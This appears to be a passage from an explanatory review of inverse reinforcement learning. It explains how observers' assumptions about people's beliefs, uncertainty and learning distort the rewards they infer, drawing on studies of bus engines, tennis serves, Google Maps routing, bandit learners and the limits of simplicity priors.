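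Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, measured observers' starting assumptions directly. In their experiment, one person repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing points with a stranger, and another person predicted the choices. The predictors correctly expected self-interest to dominate. They also expected choosers to dislike being behind the stranger more than being ahead, but the choosers' decisions showed the opposite.

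The predictors could correct this mistake because they saw each choice after predicting it, and because the payoffs were visible, so false beliefs about the payoffs could not explain a surprising choice. When beliefs are hidden too, an observer could watch the student take the same detour every day and never correct a wrong prior.

Baker and colleagues suggest that people may too readily presume that others are rational. People probably plan well when looking for food in a small space, so observers who expect efficient behaviour there will often be right. The same expectation could mislead them about decisions that people plan badly. The main analysis left out five scenarios in which the student's path did not fit a rational plan, so it does not test how well the model predicts judgements about such behaviour.

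Assumptions that work for familiar people may also fail for others. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a driver who learnt to watch for ice in North Dakota and one from southern California who has learnt to ignore it. A North Dakotan who assumes that every driver watches for ice might see the Californian drive over a frozen patch and conclude that she enjoys the risk.

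## Field data on real decisions

Outside simulations and laboratories, researchers don't know the decision-maker's true reward or beliefs. They usually fix one of the two by assumption, most often the beliefs.

### Why economists assume accurate beliefs

Rust's study of Harold Zurcher's bus engines is the standard case. In the general form that Rawat and Rust give, the probability of such data is a product over all months of

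π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a)

The second factor contains no costs, so the analyst can estimate T from the odometer readings alone. A computer then searches over possible costs. For each set of costs, it solves the soft Bellman equation with that T, works out how often Zurcher would replace an engine at each mileage, and compares the answer with what he did. Economists call this the nested fixed point algorithm, because it solves a planning problem inside a search. With T already estimated, the analyst needs Zurcher's decisions only to identify the costs.

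Once analysts have estimated the costs or preferences, they can predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation to learn from. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under that tax and calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

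Todd and Wolpin (2006) fitted a model of schooling to the control group of an experiment with school subsidies in Mexico, and it accurately predicted how the treatment group responded. This accuracy is only weak evidence that the families had accurate beliefs, because a subsidy mainly changes payoffs, and a model that is wrong about beliefs may still predict the response roughly right.

The assumption rules out people who are still learning, people who are persistently wrong, and people who expect different things in the same situation.

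A simplified engine problem with made-up numbers shows how a manager's wrong belief can distort the costs an analyst infers. An engine is either fresh or worn, and a fresh engine becomes worn in 10% of months. The manager replaces only worn engines. Running a worn engine costs 1 a month, while replacing it costs 2.9 and provides a fresh engine the next month. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. With accurate beliefs, the manager would replace a worn engine 47% of the time. But he thinks fresh engines wear out in half of all months, so replacement seems less worthwhile and he does it only 30% of the time. An analyst who knows the running cost and assumes the manager knows the true wear rate infers a replacement cost of 4.9 instead of 2.9.

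Newer "model-free" methods learn directly from the observed transitions without estimating T. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume that people's beliefs are accurate. One of their examples is a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read fiction in instalments and decide after each chapter whether to continue. In such a model, a reader who wrongly expects the next chapter to be dull would look like someone who gets little out of reading.

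### Professional tennis serves

In tennis, researchers can fix the reward instead. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen et al., 2025) studies where professionals aim their serves. One player serves for a whole game, which is won by the first player to have at least four points and a lead of two. A server who misses the first serve of a point gets a second. The model gives the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, which is a safer assumption than most about what people want. This assumption also rules out explaining a serve to the left by a preference for serving left.

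The data come from the Match Charting Project, an online database in which volunteers record professional tennis matches. Anderson and colleagues downloaded 3,587 matches with 548,302 serves, each to the receiver's left, right or body. Their main analysis covers ten pairings among Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic, Andy Murray, Pete Sampras and Andre Agassi, all on hard courts.

The server's beliefs concern the odds that a serve in each direction lands in and that he then wins the rally. These odds can vary with the side of the court, between first and second serves, and with the direction of earlier serves, an effect that Anderson and colleagues call muscle memory. They estimate the *objective* odds only from what happened to the serves. They estimate the *subjective* odds from the server's choices as well, assuming that he chooses sensibly and wants to win. They can estimate the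 subjective odds because the reward is known, as in the theorem on recovering world models.

All six players vary their direction, and the estimates of λ are small, so random noise explains little of the variation. A player who cares only about winning has a reason to mix directions only if the directions seem about equally good. The subjective odds therefore make the directions closer to equal than they really are. In nine of the ten pairings, Anderson and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the directions have equal objective chances of winning the point.

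The subjective odds are the values that maximise the sum of log π(a | s) and the log-probability of each serve's outcome, which is Wei and colleagues' formula with κ = 1. The estimate is therefore a compromise between explaining the choices and predicting the outcomes, rather than a direct measurement of what the players think. The choices alone show how a server compares directions, but they are much weaker evidence of how often he expects to win.

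The server's beliefs also appear more or less wrong depending on how far ahead he plans. The table gives the percentage of service games the server won, the percentage each set of subjective odds implies, and the percentage he could win by serving optimally at the objective odds.

| Server and receiver | Games actually won | Subjective odds, if he plans for the whole game | Subjective odds, if he plans for the current point | Best serving at the objective odds |
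|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federer to Nadal | 80 | 75 | 83 | 89 |
| Nadal to Federer | 79 | 64 | 81 | 88 |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81 | 76 | 82 | 88 |
| Djokovic to Federer | 78 | 75 | 78 | 87 |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71 | 65 | 71 | 92 |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83 | 80 | 85 | 94 |
| Djokovic to Murray | 79 | 75 | 79 | 91 |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72 | 58 | 72 | 87 |
| Sampras to Agassi | 89 | 76 | 87 | 95 |
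| Agassi to Sampras | 87 | 72 | 85 | 94 |

If the servers plan for the whole game, their beliefs are too pessimistic in every pairing, by 3 to 16 percentage points. If they plan only for the current point, their beliefs about how often they win are about right, and they are wrong mainly about which serves work best. Whole-game planning fits best for one pairing, current-point planning for four, and single-serve planning for three. For the other two, a flexible description of the serves that assumes nothing about planning fits better than all three.

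Anderson and colleagues conclude that wrong beliefs, not poor planning, cause most of the loss. A server who planned only for the current point but knew the objective odds would have a chance of winning within about one percentage point of the maximum. Tennis scoring magnifies small errors. If every point is an independent draw, raising the chance of winning a point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to about 62%. The best strategies are often simple. For example, Djokovic should generally aim his first serves at Nadal's backhand, but he aims only 43% of them there.

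This argument assumes that the servers choose well given the odds they believe. A server who knows the objective odds but picks directions out of habit could produce the same record, just as slow reactions could explain the play in Lunar Lander. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that little work has been done on how to distinguish an inability to optimise from irrational beliefs.

### What the tennis result depends on

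The result also depends on several restrictions on the odds. Estimating the odds separately for every score, serve history and direction would take thousands of numbers, but a typical pairing has only 100 to 200 service games. Anderson and colleagues therefore describe the odds with 32 numbers. They also assume that the odds stay the same from game to game and year to year. Serve outcomes are consistent with this, but in eight of the ten pairings the choice of directions changed over the years, perhaps because the players were learning or experimenting.

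The database does not record the speed or spin of a serve, or where the receiver stands. The objective odds average over all of these, and the last column of the table assumes that the receiver would not react to a new strategy. Anderson and colleagues advise players against adopting the best strategies they found, because a receiver could learn to predict them. Nobody has tested the predicted gains on court.

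Walker and Wooders (2001) found that professionals win equally often with serves to the left and right, and several later studies agreed. Anderson and colleagues reject equal chances of winning the point for nine pairings when they include muscle memory, but for only two when they leave it out. Yet earlier serve directions have a statistically significant effect on the outcomes of serves in only two pairings. They suggest that receivers may shift position and cancel the effect, but much of the evidence for unequal odds still depends on an effect that barely appears in the outcomes.

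Chance may also inflate the calculated strategies' advantage over the players. With few games, some directions look better than they are, and the calculated best strategy favours those directions. Anderson and colleagues tested their strategies against 500 random variations of the estimated odds, and the strategies still did better than the players. But the variations centre on the same estimates that produced the strategies, so this check cannot remove the bias. A stronger test would be to choose the strategy using half of the games and evaluate it on the other half.

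Checking the inferred beliefs by asking the players might also mislead. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) finds that college players in an experiment named targets that were more aggressive than was best for them, while their serves centred on safer spots, much closer to the optimum. A researcher who relied on the stated targets would have underestimated the players' judgement.

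### Routes on Google Maps

When people choose a route, nobody knows their reward function in advance. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function to 110 million trips that people made with the app's navigation switched on. The states are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are turns. The reward function has 360 million parameters and combines a neural network, which uses features such as predicted travel time, distance and road type, with a separate number for each road segment.

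The baseline was a system that minimises travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The learned model's recommended route exactly matched the traveller's route 15.9% more often than the baseline's for driving, and 24.1% more often for two-wheelers such as mopeds. These gains are relative, and for driving worldwide the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. Exact matching measures how well the model predicts what people do, so a route that copies their mistakes counts as a success.

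The model assumes that travellers know where every turn in the road network leads. It uses the travel times that Google predicts from historical traffic both to describe the roads and to explain people's choices. Its best version lets travellers choose somewhat randomly over the next ten steps, but assumes they follow the highest-reward path after that. To plan this way, they would have to know the best route to their destination from every place they might reach.

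Navigation apps make it more reasonable to assume that drivers choose routes as if they knew the road network, because someone who follows directions does not need to know the roads. But if a driver detours around a traffic jam that appears in the app and not in the model's historical averages, the model will attribute her detour to a preference. And if people follow the app's recommendations, the inferred reward will partly reflect those recommendations.

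A learner that assumes drivers know every route would mistake ignorance of a route for dislike of it. Suppose a back lane saves 4 minutes, drivers care only about time, and λ is worth one minute. Drivers who know the lane take it 98% of the time, but only 20% of drivers know it, so just under 20% use it. The learner would infer that drivers dislike the lane as much as they dislike 5.4 extra minutes of driving. An app that recommends the route with the highest inferred reward would then send everyone on the slower route, including the drivers who would benefit most from hearing about the lane.

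A case in Nottingham shows that the model's rewards absorb factual errors. The map wrongly marked a good route as private property because of a gate that is never closed, and the model started with a large penalty for using it. Drivers used it anyway, and the model corrected the error by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward, although drivers presumably have no preference for passing the gate. If the drivers had been wrong instead of the map, their error would have gone into the same parameter, and we could not tell from its value which had happened.

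These road-by-road parameters account for much of the improvement. In nine test cities, exact route matches for driving rose from 42.7% with the hand-tuned system to 46.3% with the neural network. Barnes and colleagues then added a parameter for each stretch of road, which raised the figure to 50.3%. Those parameters can represent local tastes, errors in the map, or roads that few people know about. Barnes and colleagues find that a reward learnt in one region predicts routes less well in another, which they attribute to local preferences. Differences in local knowledge could have the same effect.

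They accept that the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want, because some of the recorded routes are poor.

### Predictions that hold for every compatible reward

Analysts do not always need to find the true reward. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), whom Rawat and Rust cite, prove that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour. They describe their results as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism".

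The shaping formula shows which predictions these are. If beliefs are accurate, all the rewards that fit the data differ only by shaping under T. Suppose the government pays a fixed subsidy for each new engine. Adding the same amount to every compatible reward leaves the differences between them unchanged, so they still differ only by shaping and all predict the same new behaviour. To calculate that behaviour, the analyst must know what the subsidy is worth in units of λ. The rewards also agree on what happens if the government bans an option, because shaping shifts the values of all the remaining actions equally.

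Other predictions depend on which reward the analyst picks. A 10% change in the reward for one action is a different amount under different compatible rewards. If engines become more durable, T changes and the shaping terms no longer cancel.

van der Laan and colleagues extend this approach from behaviour to welfare. Their result about differences in value between policies also covers the policy a person would adopt after losing some of her options. Their method allows flexible machine learning estimates of the behaviour and the dynamics, and still gives valid confidence intervals. But these intervals allow for sampling error, not for mistaken beliefs.

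If beliefs may be wrong, only part of this robustness remains. We can derive this from Cao and colleagues' formula. For any given believed dynamics B, the rewards that fit differ only by shaping under B, so they all predict the same response to a fixed subsidy, but that prediction changes with B.

In the simplified engine problem, the manager replaces a worn engine 30% of the time, and the government then introduces a permanent subsidy worth 1 for each replacement. Fresh engines wear out in 10% of months, but the manager thinks they wear out in half of all months. An analyst who assumes the manager knows the true rate predicts that he will now replace a worn engine 39% of the time. He actually replaces one 44% of the time, because he expects only a short wait before the next engine is worn and he can claim the subsidy again.

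The analyst can predict his response to a surprise one-month subsidy without knowing his costs, his beliefs about wear or his discount factor. His expectations about later months don't change, so the value of replacing the engine rises by exactly 1. This multiplies the odds of replacement by e and raises the replacement rate from 30% to 54%. A one-month ban on an option is just as predictable, because the odds among the remaining options stay the same.

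These predictions still assume that the manager is soft-optimal and that the subsidy does not change his beliefs. They fail if, for example, he takes cheap engines as a sign of poor quality. They also cover only what he will do, not whether the subsidy leaves him better off. That depends on the engines' actual lifespan and what he actually pays for them, which his decisions alone are not enough to determine.

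## Telling acknowledged uncertainty from confident false belief

Someone with a false belief about the world may be certain of it or may know that she could be wrong. Two people can walk past an open shop because they think its door is locked, but only the one who is unsure would welcome a chance to check. The believed dynamics B include the probabilities a person uses to plan, but not how much she expects to learn.

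### Why one choice cannot tell them apart

Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that a shop's door is open today. The first is sure that the owner tosses a coin every morning to decide. The second thinks that the door is either always open or always locked, and has no idea which. If the door is always open, the first person has a confident false belief, while the second is uncertain and knows it. With only one day and one choice to make, they behave identically, because both assign the same probability to the door being open.

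More generally, a person who is unsure about the dynamics gives weights w₁, w₂ and so on to several possibilities T₁, T₂ and so on. In a one-step choice she acts exactly like someone who is sure of the average,

B(s′ | s, a) = w₁ T₁(s′ | s, a) + w₂ T₂(s′ | s, a) + …

Softmax probabilities depend only on expected reward, which depends only on the total weight on each outcome. The human feedback that Lang and colleagues study has the same limit, since it depends only on the return a person expects.

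### Planning over beliefs

When several choices follow one another, a person can learn from the first and use it in the second. To model this, researchers let her plan with a *belief* b, which gives a probability to every possible state of the world, including fixed facts she is unsure of, such as whether the door is always locked. After each observation o she updates b by Bayes' rule. This is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the set-up that *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) and similar work invert to infer goals and beliefs from actions. The value of an action becomes

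Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′), summing over states s and observations o

where b′ is her belief after she takes action a and observes o. The first sum is the average that governs one-step choices. The second depends on how her belief would change, so two people with the same average can value an action differently.

The *value of information* is the amount by which a person expects to do better if she finds something out before she chooses. Take a shop that is worth 10 to her, behind a door that may be locked. Another shop nearby is worth 6 and is certainly open. If she tries the door and finds it locked, she loses 1 in wasted effort and goes to the other shop, which leaves her with 5. When she thinks the door is open with probability p, trying it is worth

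10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p

This exceeds 6 only if p is above 0.2.

If she tries the door, an observer can learn which shop she prefers without knowing p. Assuming that she always takes the option she thinks best and gets no pleasure from trying doors, she tries the door only if the shop behind it is worth more than 5 + 1/p to her, which is at least 6 for every possible p. The observer learns much less if she walks past. She may be sure that the door is locked, she may think the chance that it is open is below 0.2, or she may know that it is open and like the other shop better.

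Suppose she can look through a window first. If she could look without any loss, she could expect 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p. Looking is worth 4p to her if she would otherwise walk past, and 1 − p if she would otherwise try the door. Its value is highest, at 0.8, when p is 0.2, and zero when she is certain either way. If an observer who knows what the shops are worth to her sees her give up 0.5 to look, p must be between 0.125 and 0.5.

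### What separates them over time

Information is worth more when she can use it repeatedly. Suppose she will shop for N days and thinks the door is either always open or always locked. If she tries it on the first day and it is open, she gains 4 every day. If it is locked, she loses 1 once. Trying is worthwhile if p, her probability that the door is open, is above 1 / (4N + 1), which is 20% for one day and 2.4% for ten days. If she is instead sure that the door is open at random on a known share of days, trying it teaches her nothing useful about tomorrow, so her threshold stays at 20% for any N.

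The table compares four people who would all walk past the door if they had one day and no chance to look. The shop behind it is worth 10 to the first three and 4 to the last.

| Who she is | Pays 0.3 to look, with one day | Tries the door, with ten days | Goes in if she sees it open | Tries it again the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost sure it is always locked (99.9%) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
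| Thinks it is always locked (90%) or always open (10%) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sure it is open one day in ten, at random | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Knows it is open, prefers the other shop | No | No | No | No |

Going out of her way to look is evidence of doubt, and her reaction to an open door shows whether she wants what is behind it. The first person can learn from the open door only because she has 0.1% of doubt. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability, so if hers were exactly zero, nothing she saw could raise it, and she would have to explain the open door in some other way.

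Hedging is also evidence of doubt. Suppose a longer path passes both shops. Taking it lowers her reward by 0.3, but she loses nothing more if the door is locked, so she ends up with 9.7 or 5.7. This path is her best choice when p is between 7.5% and 70%. If she were certain whether the door was open or locked, she would go straight to the shop she believed she could enter.

These tests still depend on what the observer knows about her costs. She may choose not to look simply because looking is more trouble than the observer thinks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) estimates the cost of acquiring information along with the utility. It gives a set of utilities and costs that fit the behaviour, because more than one pair can fit the same data.

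A prior on how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs are, such as the one Wei and colleagues use, does not distinguish acknowledged uncertainty from confident false belief either, since she can be right but unsure, or wrong but certain.

### Exploration mistaken for a taste

Suppose a traveller visits a new town each day, and each town has the same two kinds of shop. She knows that half of the doors are locked but not which ones, so she tries every door. A learner that makes the accurate-belief assumption treats her as knowing which doors are locked. It can then explain why she tries locked doors as readily as open ones only by inferring that she gets a reward of at least 1 from trying a locked door. An assistant that inferred a reward slightly above 1, and had a record of which doors were locked, would take her to those doors, although she only wanted to be told which ones they were.

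Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) produced this mistake in simulations for *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*. An agent has to reach a target in a room with a light on one side. Its view of its own position is noisy, and gets noisier further from the light. It therefore walks towards the light, away from the target, until it knows where it is, and then turns back. It gets no reward for being near the light. Straub and colleagues gave 100 of the agent's paths to two learners, which had to infer the target, the agent's perceptual noise and any reward for being near the light.

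Both learners identified the target. The one that modeled what the agent could know at each step also estimated the noise roughly correctly and inferred almost no preference for the light. The other, which had no model of limited perception, inferred that the agent wanted to be on the same side of the room as the light.

In four other simulated tasks, including reaching with an arm and balancing a pole on a cart, the first learner's typical error was 11% to 41% of the true parameter value, compared with 93% to 382% for the second. But Straub and colleagues gave the first learner the correct form of the agent's perception, costs and movement, so it had only a few parameters to estimate. The agent also knew how poor its own perception was. They warn that the answers may become ambiguous when there are many more parameters.

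A deadline could help distinguish someone who explores to learn something useful from someone who simply enjoys unfamiliar things. The second person in the table, who thinks there is a 10% chance that the door is unlocked, tries it if she has at least three days left but not if she has one or two. Someone who enjoys trying doors would also try it on her last day, and would have less use for a sign showing which doors were locked.

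### Confident error mistaken for indifference

A learner can make the opposite mistake about people who do not explore. Alice in the bakery example never looks for a way through the buildings because it doesn't occur to her that there is one. Likewise, a person who is sure that the door is locked may walk past it every day while it is unlocked. A learner that assumes she knows it is unlocked infers that the shop is worth at most 6 to her, so it has no reason to mention the door, although telling her would gain her 4 a day.

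A learner that allows for doubt can still infer the wrong reward. Suppose it assumes that everyone gives the door at least a 5% chance of being always open. With ten days ahead, a person with that much doubt would try the door if the shop behind it were worth more than 7.9. She doesn't try it, so the learner concludes that the shop is worth less than that. With a hundred days ahead, the limit falls to 6.2, and the learner concludes that she hardly cares which shop she visits. The more useful it would have been to check the door, the more strongly the learner treats her not checking as evidence against a preference she really has.

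### What decisions under doubt reveal

A person's uncertainty makes her preferences easier to infer if the observer knows how likely she thinks each outcome is. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor incurs a loss of c if she treats a healthy patient and 1 − c if she fails to treat a sick one. She minimizes her expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c.

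An observer who sees many borderline cases can find the probability at which the doctor switches, and so learn c. The number of decisions required grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and falls if more patients are close to the doctor's threshold. If every case is clear-cut, doctors with very different values of c make the same decisions, so the observer cannot learn c.

The door has the same structure. She loses 1 by trying it when it is locked and 4 by walking past when it is open, so she tries it when the chance that it is open is above 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If that chance varies from day to day, an observer can infer from the probability at which she switches that the shop behind the door is worth 10.

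Laidlaw and Russell assume that the decision-maker and the observer both know the true probabilities. They relax this assumption only to allow a doctor who ignores some of the information in front of her, and prove that under certain conditions the observer can still recover c exactly, even without knowing what she ignores. Other errors in the decision-maker's beliefs carry over into the observer's estimate, as they do with Amin and Singh's gambles. If the shopper always thinks the door is half as likely to be open as it really is, the observer infers that the shop is worth 7.5.

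### Diners who may not know what is closed

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer a demonstrator's preferences, beliefs and biases at the same time. The demonstrator walks around a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. She starts with a probability that each restaurant is open, updates it by Bayes' rule when she sees the restaurant, and chooses actions by the softmax rule. She may also discount the future *hyperbolically*, so a reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value. This makes nearby rewards disproportionately tempting. A "naive" demonstrator does not foresee that she will give in to them, while a "sophisticated" one does.

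The learner calculates how likely the observed path is under every combination of these features on a grid of values. All values within fixed limits start out equally probable, so the learner has no initial bias towards accurate beliefs.

In one scenario, the demonstrator takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed, instead of the direct route past a doughnut shop. She may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The learner finds that if she was confident the noodle shop was open, her path is most likely when she likes noodles a lot. If she thought it was closed, her path gives no information about how much she likes noodles.

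Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 people knew that the demonstrator had accurate beliefs and had seen her choose the café before. They rated explanations about temptation highest. In the second, 31 people saw a path that ended at the doughnut shop and 40 saw the long way round. Neither group was told what the demonstrator knew or liked. In the explanations they wrote themselves, false beliefs and simple preferences came ahead of temptation. The learner's three leading explanations for each path matched the participants'.

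The third experiment showed 50 people a demonstrator who went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The learner assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café, and 54% of the participants agreed that she did. A learner without hyperbolic discounting would have inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The margin of error on the 54% is seven percentage points, so participants may have been evenly split, which weakens the evidence that they agreed with the learner.

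The second experiment also shows that an analysis can easily miss the difference between doubt and certainty. Evans and colleagues counted the learner as attributing a false belief when it inferred that the demonstrator gave the noodle shop more than an 85% chance of being open. This would exclude a demonstrator who thought the chance was 50% and went to check, although her path could be the same. In the door example, a person who thinks the odds are even tries the door whenever the shop behind it is worth more than 7.

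### Demonstrators who are still learning

A person who starts out ignorant and improves with practice gives the IRL algorithm another kind of evidence, because her behaviour changes as she learns. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) begins with a choice between two buttons. One usually gives an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε they swap. A demonstrator who already knows these odds reveals her taste by the button she presses, unless ε is 50%, in which case the buttons are equivalent and her choice reveals nothing. A demonstrator who is still learning presses a button, sees which fruit she gets, and becomes more likely to press it again if she likes the fruit. Her second press is equally informative about her taste whatever ε is, even if she is wrong to think that the button favours that fruit.

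In a second test, Giles and Chan built four rewards that differ only by shaping, so a demonstrator who has finished learning behaves the same under all of them. After 500 attempts by a demonstrator who was still learning, and who chose fairly carefully (λ = 0.2), the learner gave the right reward a probability close to 1. The demonstrator starts by valuing every action at zero, and shaping changes her estimates only for the actions she has tried, so her early choices differ between the four rewards. The learner can use these differences only because it has her starting estimates.

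The third test used a slippery grid of 25 squares with a hole and two prizes, each worth 0 to 4, which gives 25 possible reward functions. A demonstrator who was still learning could reveal more about her reward than a settled one when both chose loosely (λ = 0.5), but the settled one revealed more when both chose carefully (λ = 0.1). In small random environments, each attempt by a learner was less informative than one by a settled demonstrator, but many attempts by the learner revealed more in total because they gave more varied information about her preferences.

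On the grid, the learner began by giving each reward a probability of 4%. When it assumed that a demonstrator who was still learning had finished, it gave the true reward barely more than that after 181 attempts. Assuming that a demonstrator who had finished was still learning was about as bad. Errors about *how* she learns mattered much less. For one demonstrator, the learner still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% under a wide range of wrong learning rules. The first attempts were the most misleading, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before researchers record them.

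All of these demonstrators are simulated. They act on their current estimates, with some noise, and never try an action in order to learn about it. At each moment they resemble a person with a confident false belief, except that they correct their estimates when results contradict them.

Research on *bandits* studies deliberate exploration. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) infer the payoffs from the choices alone. They point out that Stuart Russell, in his original 1998 proposal for IRL, asked whether an observer could find the reward "during, rather than after, learning".

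One of their demonstrators follows a rule called *upper confidence bound*. She adds a bonus to each machine's average winnings so far and plays the machine with the highest total. The bonus is √(2 log T / n), where T is the number of rounds and n is how often she has played that machine, so it shrinks as she plays the machine more. When she switches between two machines, their totals must be nearly equal, so the gap between their averages is about the same size as the gap between their bonuses. Suppose T is 10,000 and she is switching between a machine she has played 100 times and one she has played 1,600 times. The bonuses are 0.43 and 0.11, so the first machine pays about 0.32 less per round. A learner that mistook the bonus for part of her reward would conclude that she likes unfamiliar machines.

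Guo and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an average error below 1 / (16√n) for a machine that the demonstrator plays n times on average. An observer can learn more if she explores more, and so gives up more winnings. But the observer also has to know the rule she uses to choose machines, and exploration is not enough under every rule. If she plays at random for a while and then stays with the best machine forever, her choices show only which machine that was.

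More recent work weakens that last requirement. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) notes that the inverse problem has received far less attention than the design of good exploration rules. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies an observer who does not know the demonstrator's exact rule but can estimate how likely she is to choose each option. The observer infers her possibly biased beliefs about the payoffs, and a second agent can still use those beliefs to outperform her.

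*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from general assumptions about how well the demonstrator learns. The first assumption is *no regret*, which means that her average loss per round, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. The observer can then predict her best action by guessing that it is the last one she took, but cannot infer how much worse the other actions are. The proof uses a demonstrator who takes the same action every time. She has no regret whether she values only that action or values all actions equally.

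The second assumption is that she chooses by the softmax rule and that her estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. The observer can then treat the frequencies of her actions as if she had finished learning before the first round, and its average error still shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with Giles and Chan's finding that ignoring the learning makes the observer's estimates worse, because the early rounds matter less and less as the record grows. The error shrinks more slowly if she rarely takes some of the actions.

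Both assumptions exclude the person who is sure that the door is locked. She loses 4 every day, so her regret never shrinks. Her estimate of what lies behind the door never improves because she never tries it.

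## Whether to blame false beliefs or unusual preferences

When a false belief and an unusual preference explain someone's behaviour equally well, a learner needs some other reason to favour one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simpler explanation, as scientists usually do when two theories fit the same data, is not enough to find out what people want.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

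"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes the person's beliefs, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

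Observing the policy therefore cannot rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy a machine follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

Results like this often disappear if the learner prefers simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They prove that three absurd pairs are among the simplest:

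- The planner ignores the reward and produces π, and the reward is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which is 1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for the others. She wants to do exactly what she does.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, which is −1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for the others. She always does what she most dislikes.

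To prove this, they start with the simplest compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the absurd pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest pair. (This assumes a programming language that can express these steps briefly.)

They also show that a person's real preferences and their exact opposite are about equally simple. If a planner p and a reward R fit the person's behavior, so does −R with a planner that negates any reward before applying p, because the two negations cancel.

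Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair of planner and reward is much more complex than the absurd pairs, in which the person either makes no mistakes or makes the worst possible choice every time. The true pair has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

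Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

### Replies to the argument

The conjecture is open to challenge, because the true pair may be complex and still be the simplest one that fits. If a person's behaviour comes from how she pursues what she wants, the shortest program for that behaviour might apply her planner to her reward. The absurd pairs would then need that whole program plus a few more instructions.

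The argument may also apply too widely, because a similar one could be made about physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions. An absurd theory could put the whole history of the universe into the laws and leave the starting conditions empty, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. One answer is that physicists mainly want to predict events, whereas this learner can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly and needs to know which part of it reflects what she wants.

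The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because an instruction to choose the worst option is about as long as an instruction to choose the best. Under a common version of the simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a program's probability, so a ten-bit difference would give odds of about 1,000 to 1, but the proof does not show which pair is shorter.

A learner could also use what people say, for instance that they wish they exercised more. But speech is behaviour too, so the learner has to make the reasonable normative assumption that people usually mean what they say.

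Another possibility is to assume that people are roughly rational and to learn the details of their planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps, and found "significant practical challenges".

### When only the beliefs are unknown

Less of the argument applies if the person is known to be soft-optimal and only her reward and believed dynamics are unknown. A soft-optimal person who wants nothing takes all actions equally often, so the learner can usually rule out the first absurd pair. It can also rule out many other rewards, because varying her beliefs can explain less behaviour than varying her reward can. It still can't rule out a version of the second absurd pair in which her reward is the logarithm of her policy, because that reward fits her behaviour whatever she believes.

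Opposite preferences can also fit the same behavior if they concern where actions lead. The person at the junction who turns left 80% of the time may value the café at 4 and think the probability of reaching it is 0.35 higher by the left road. But she may equally value it at −4 and think the probability is higher by the right road, by the same amount. If she cares only about which road she takes, and not about the café, the same turns can't fit a dislike of the left road, whatever she believes about where the roads lead.

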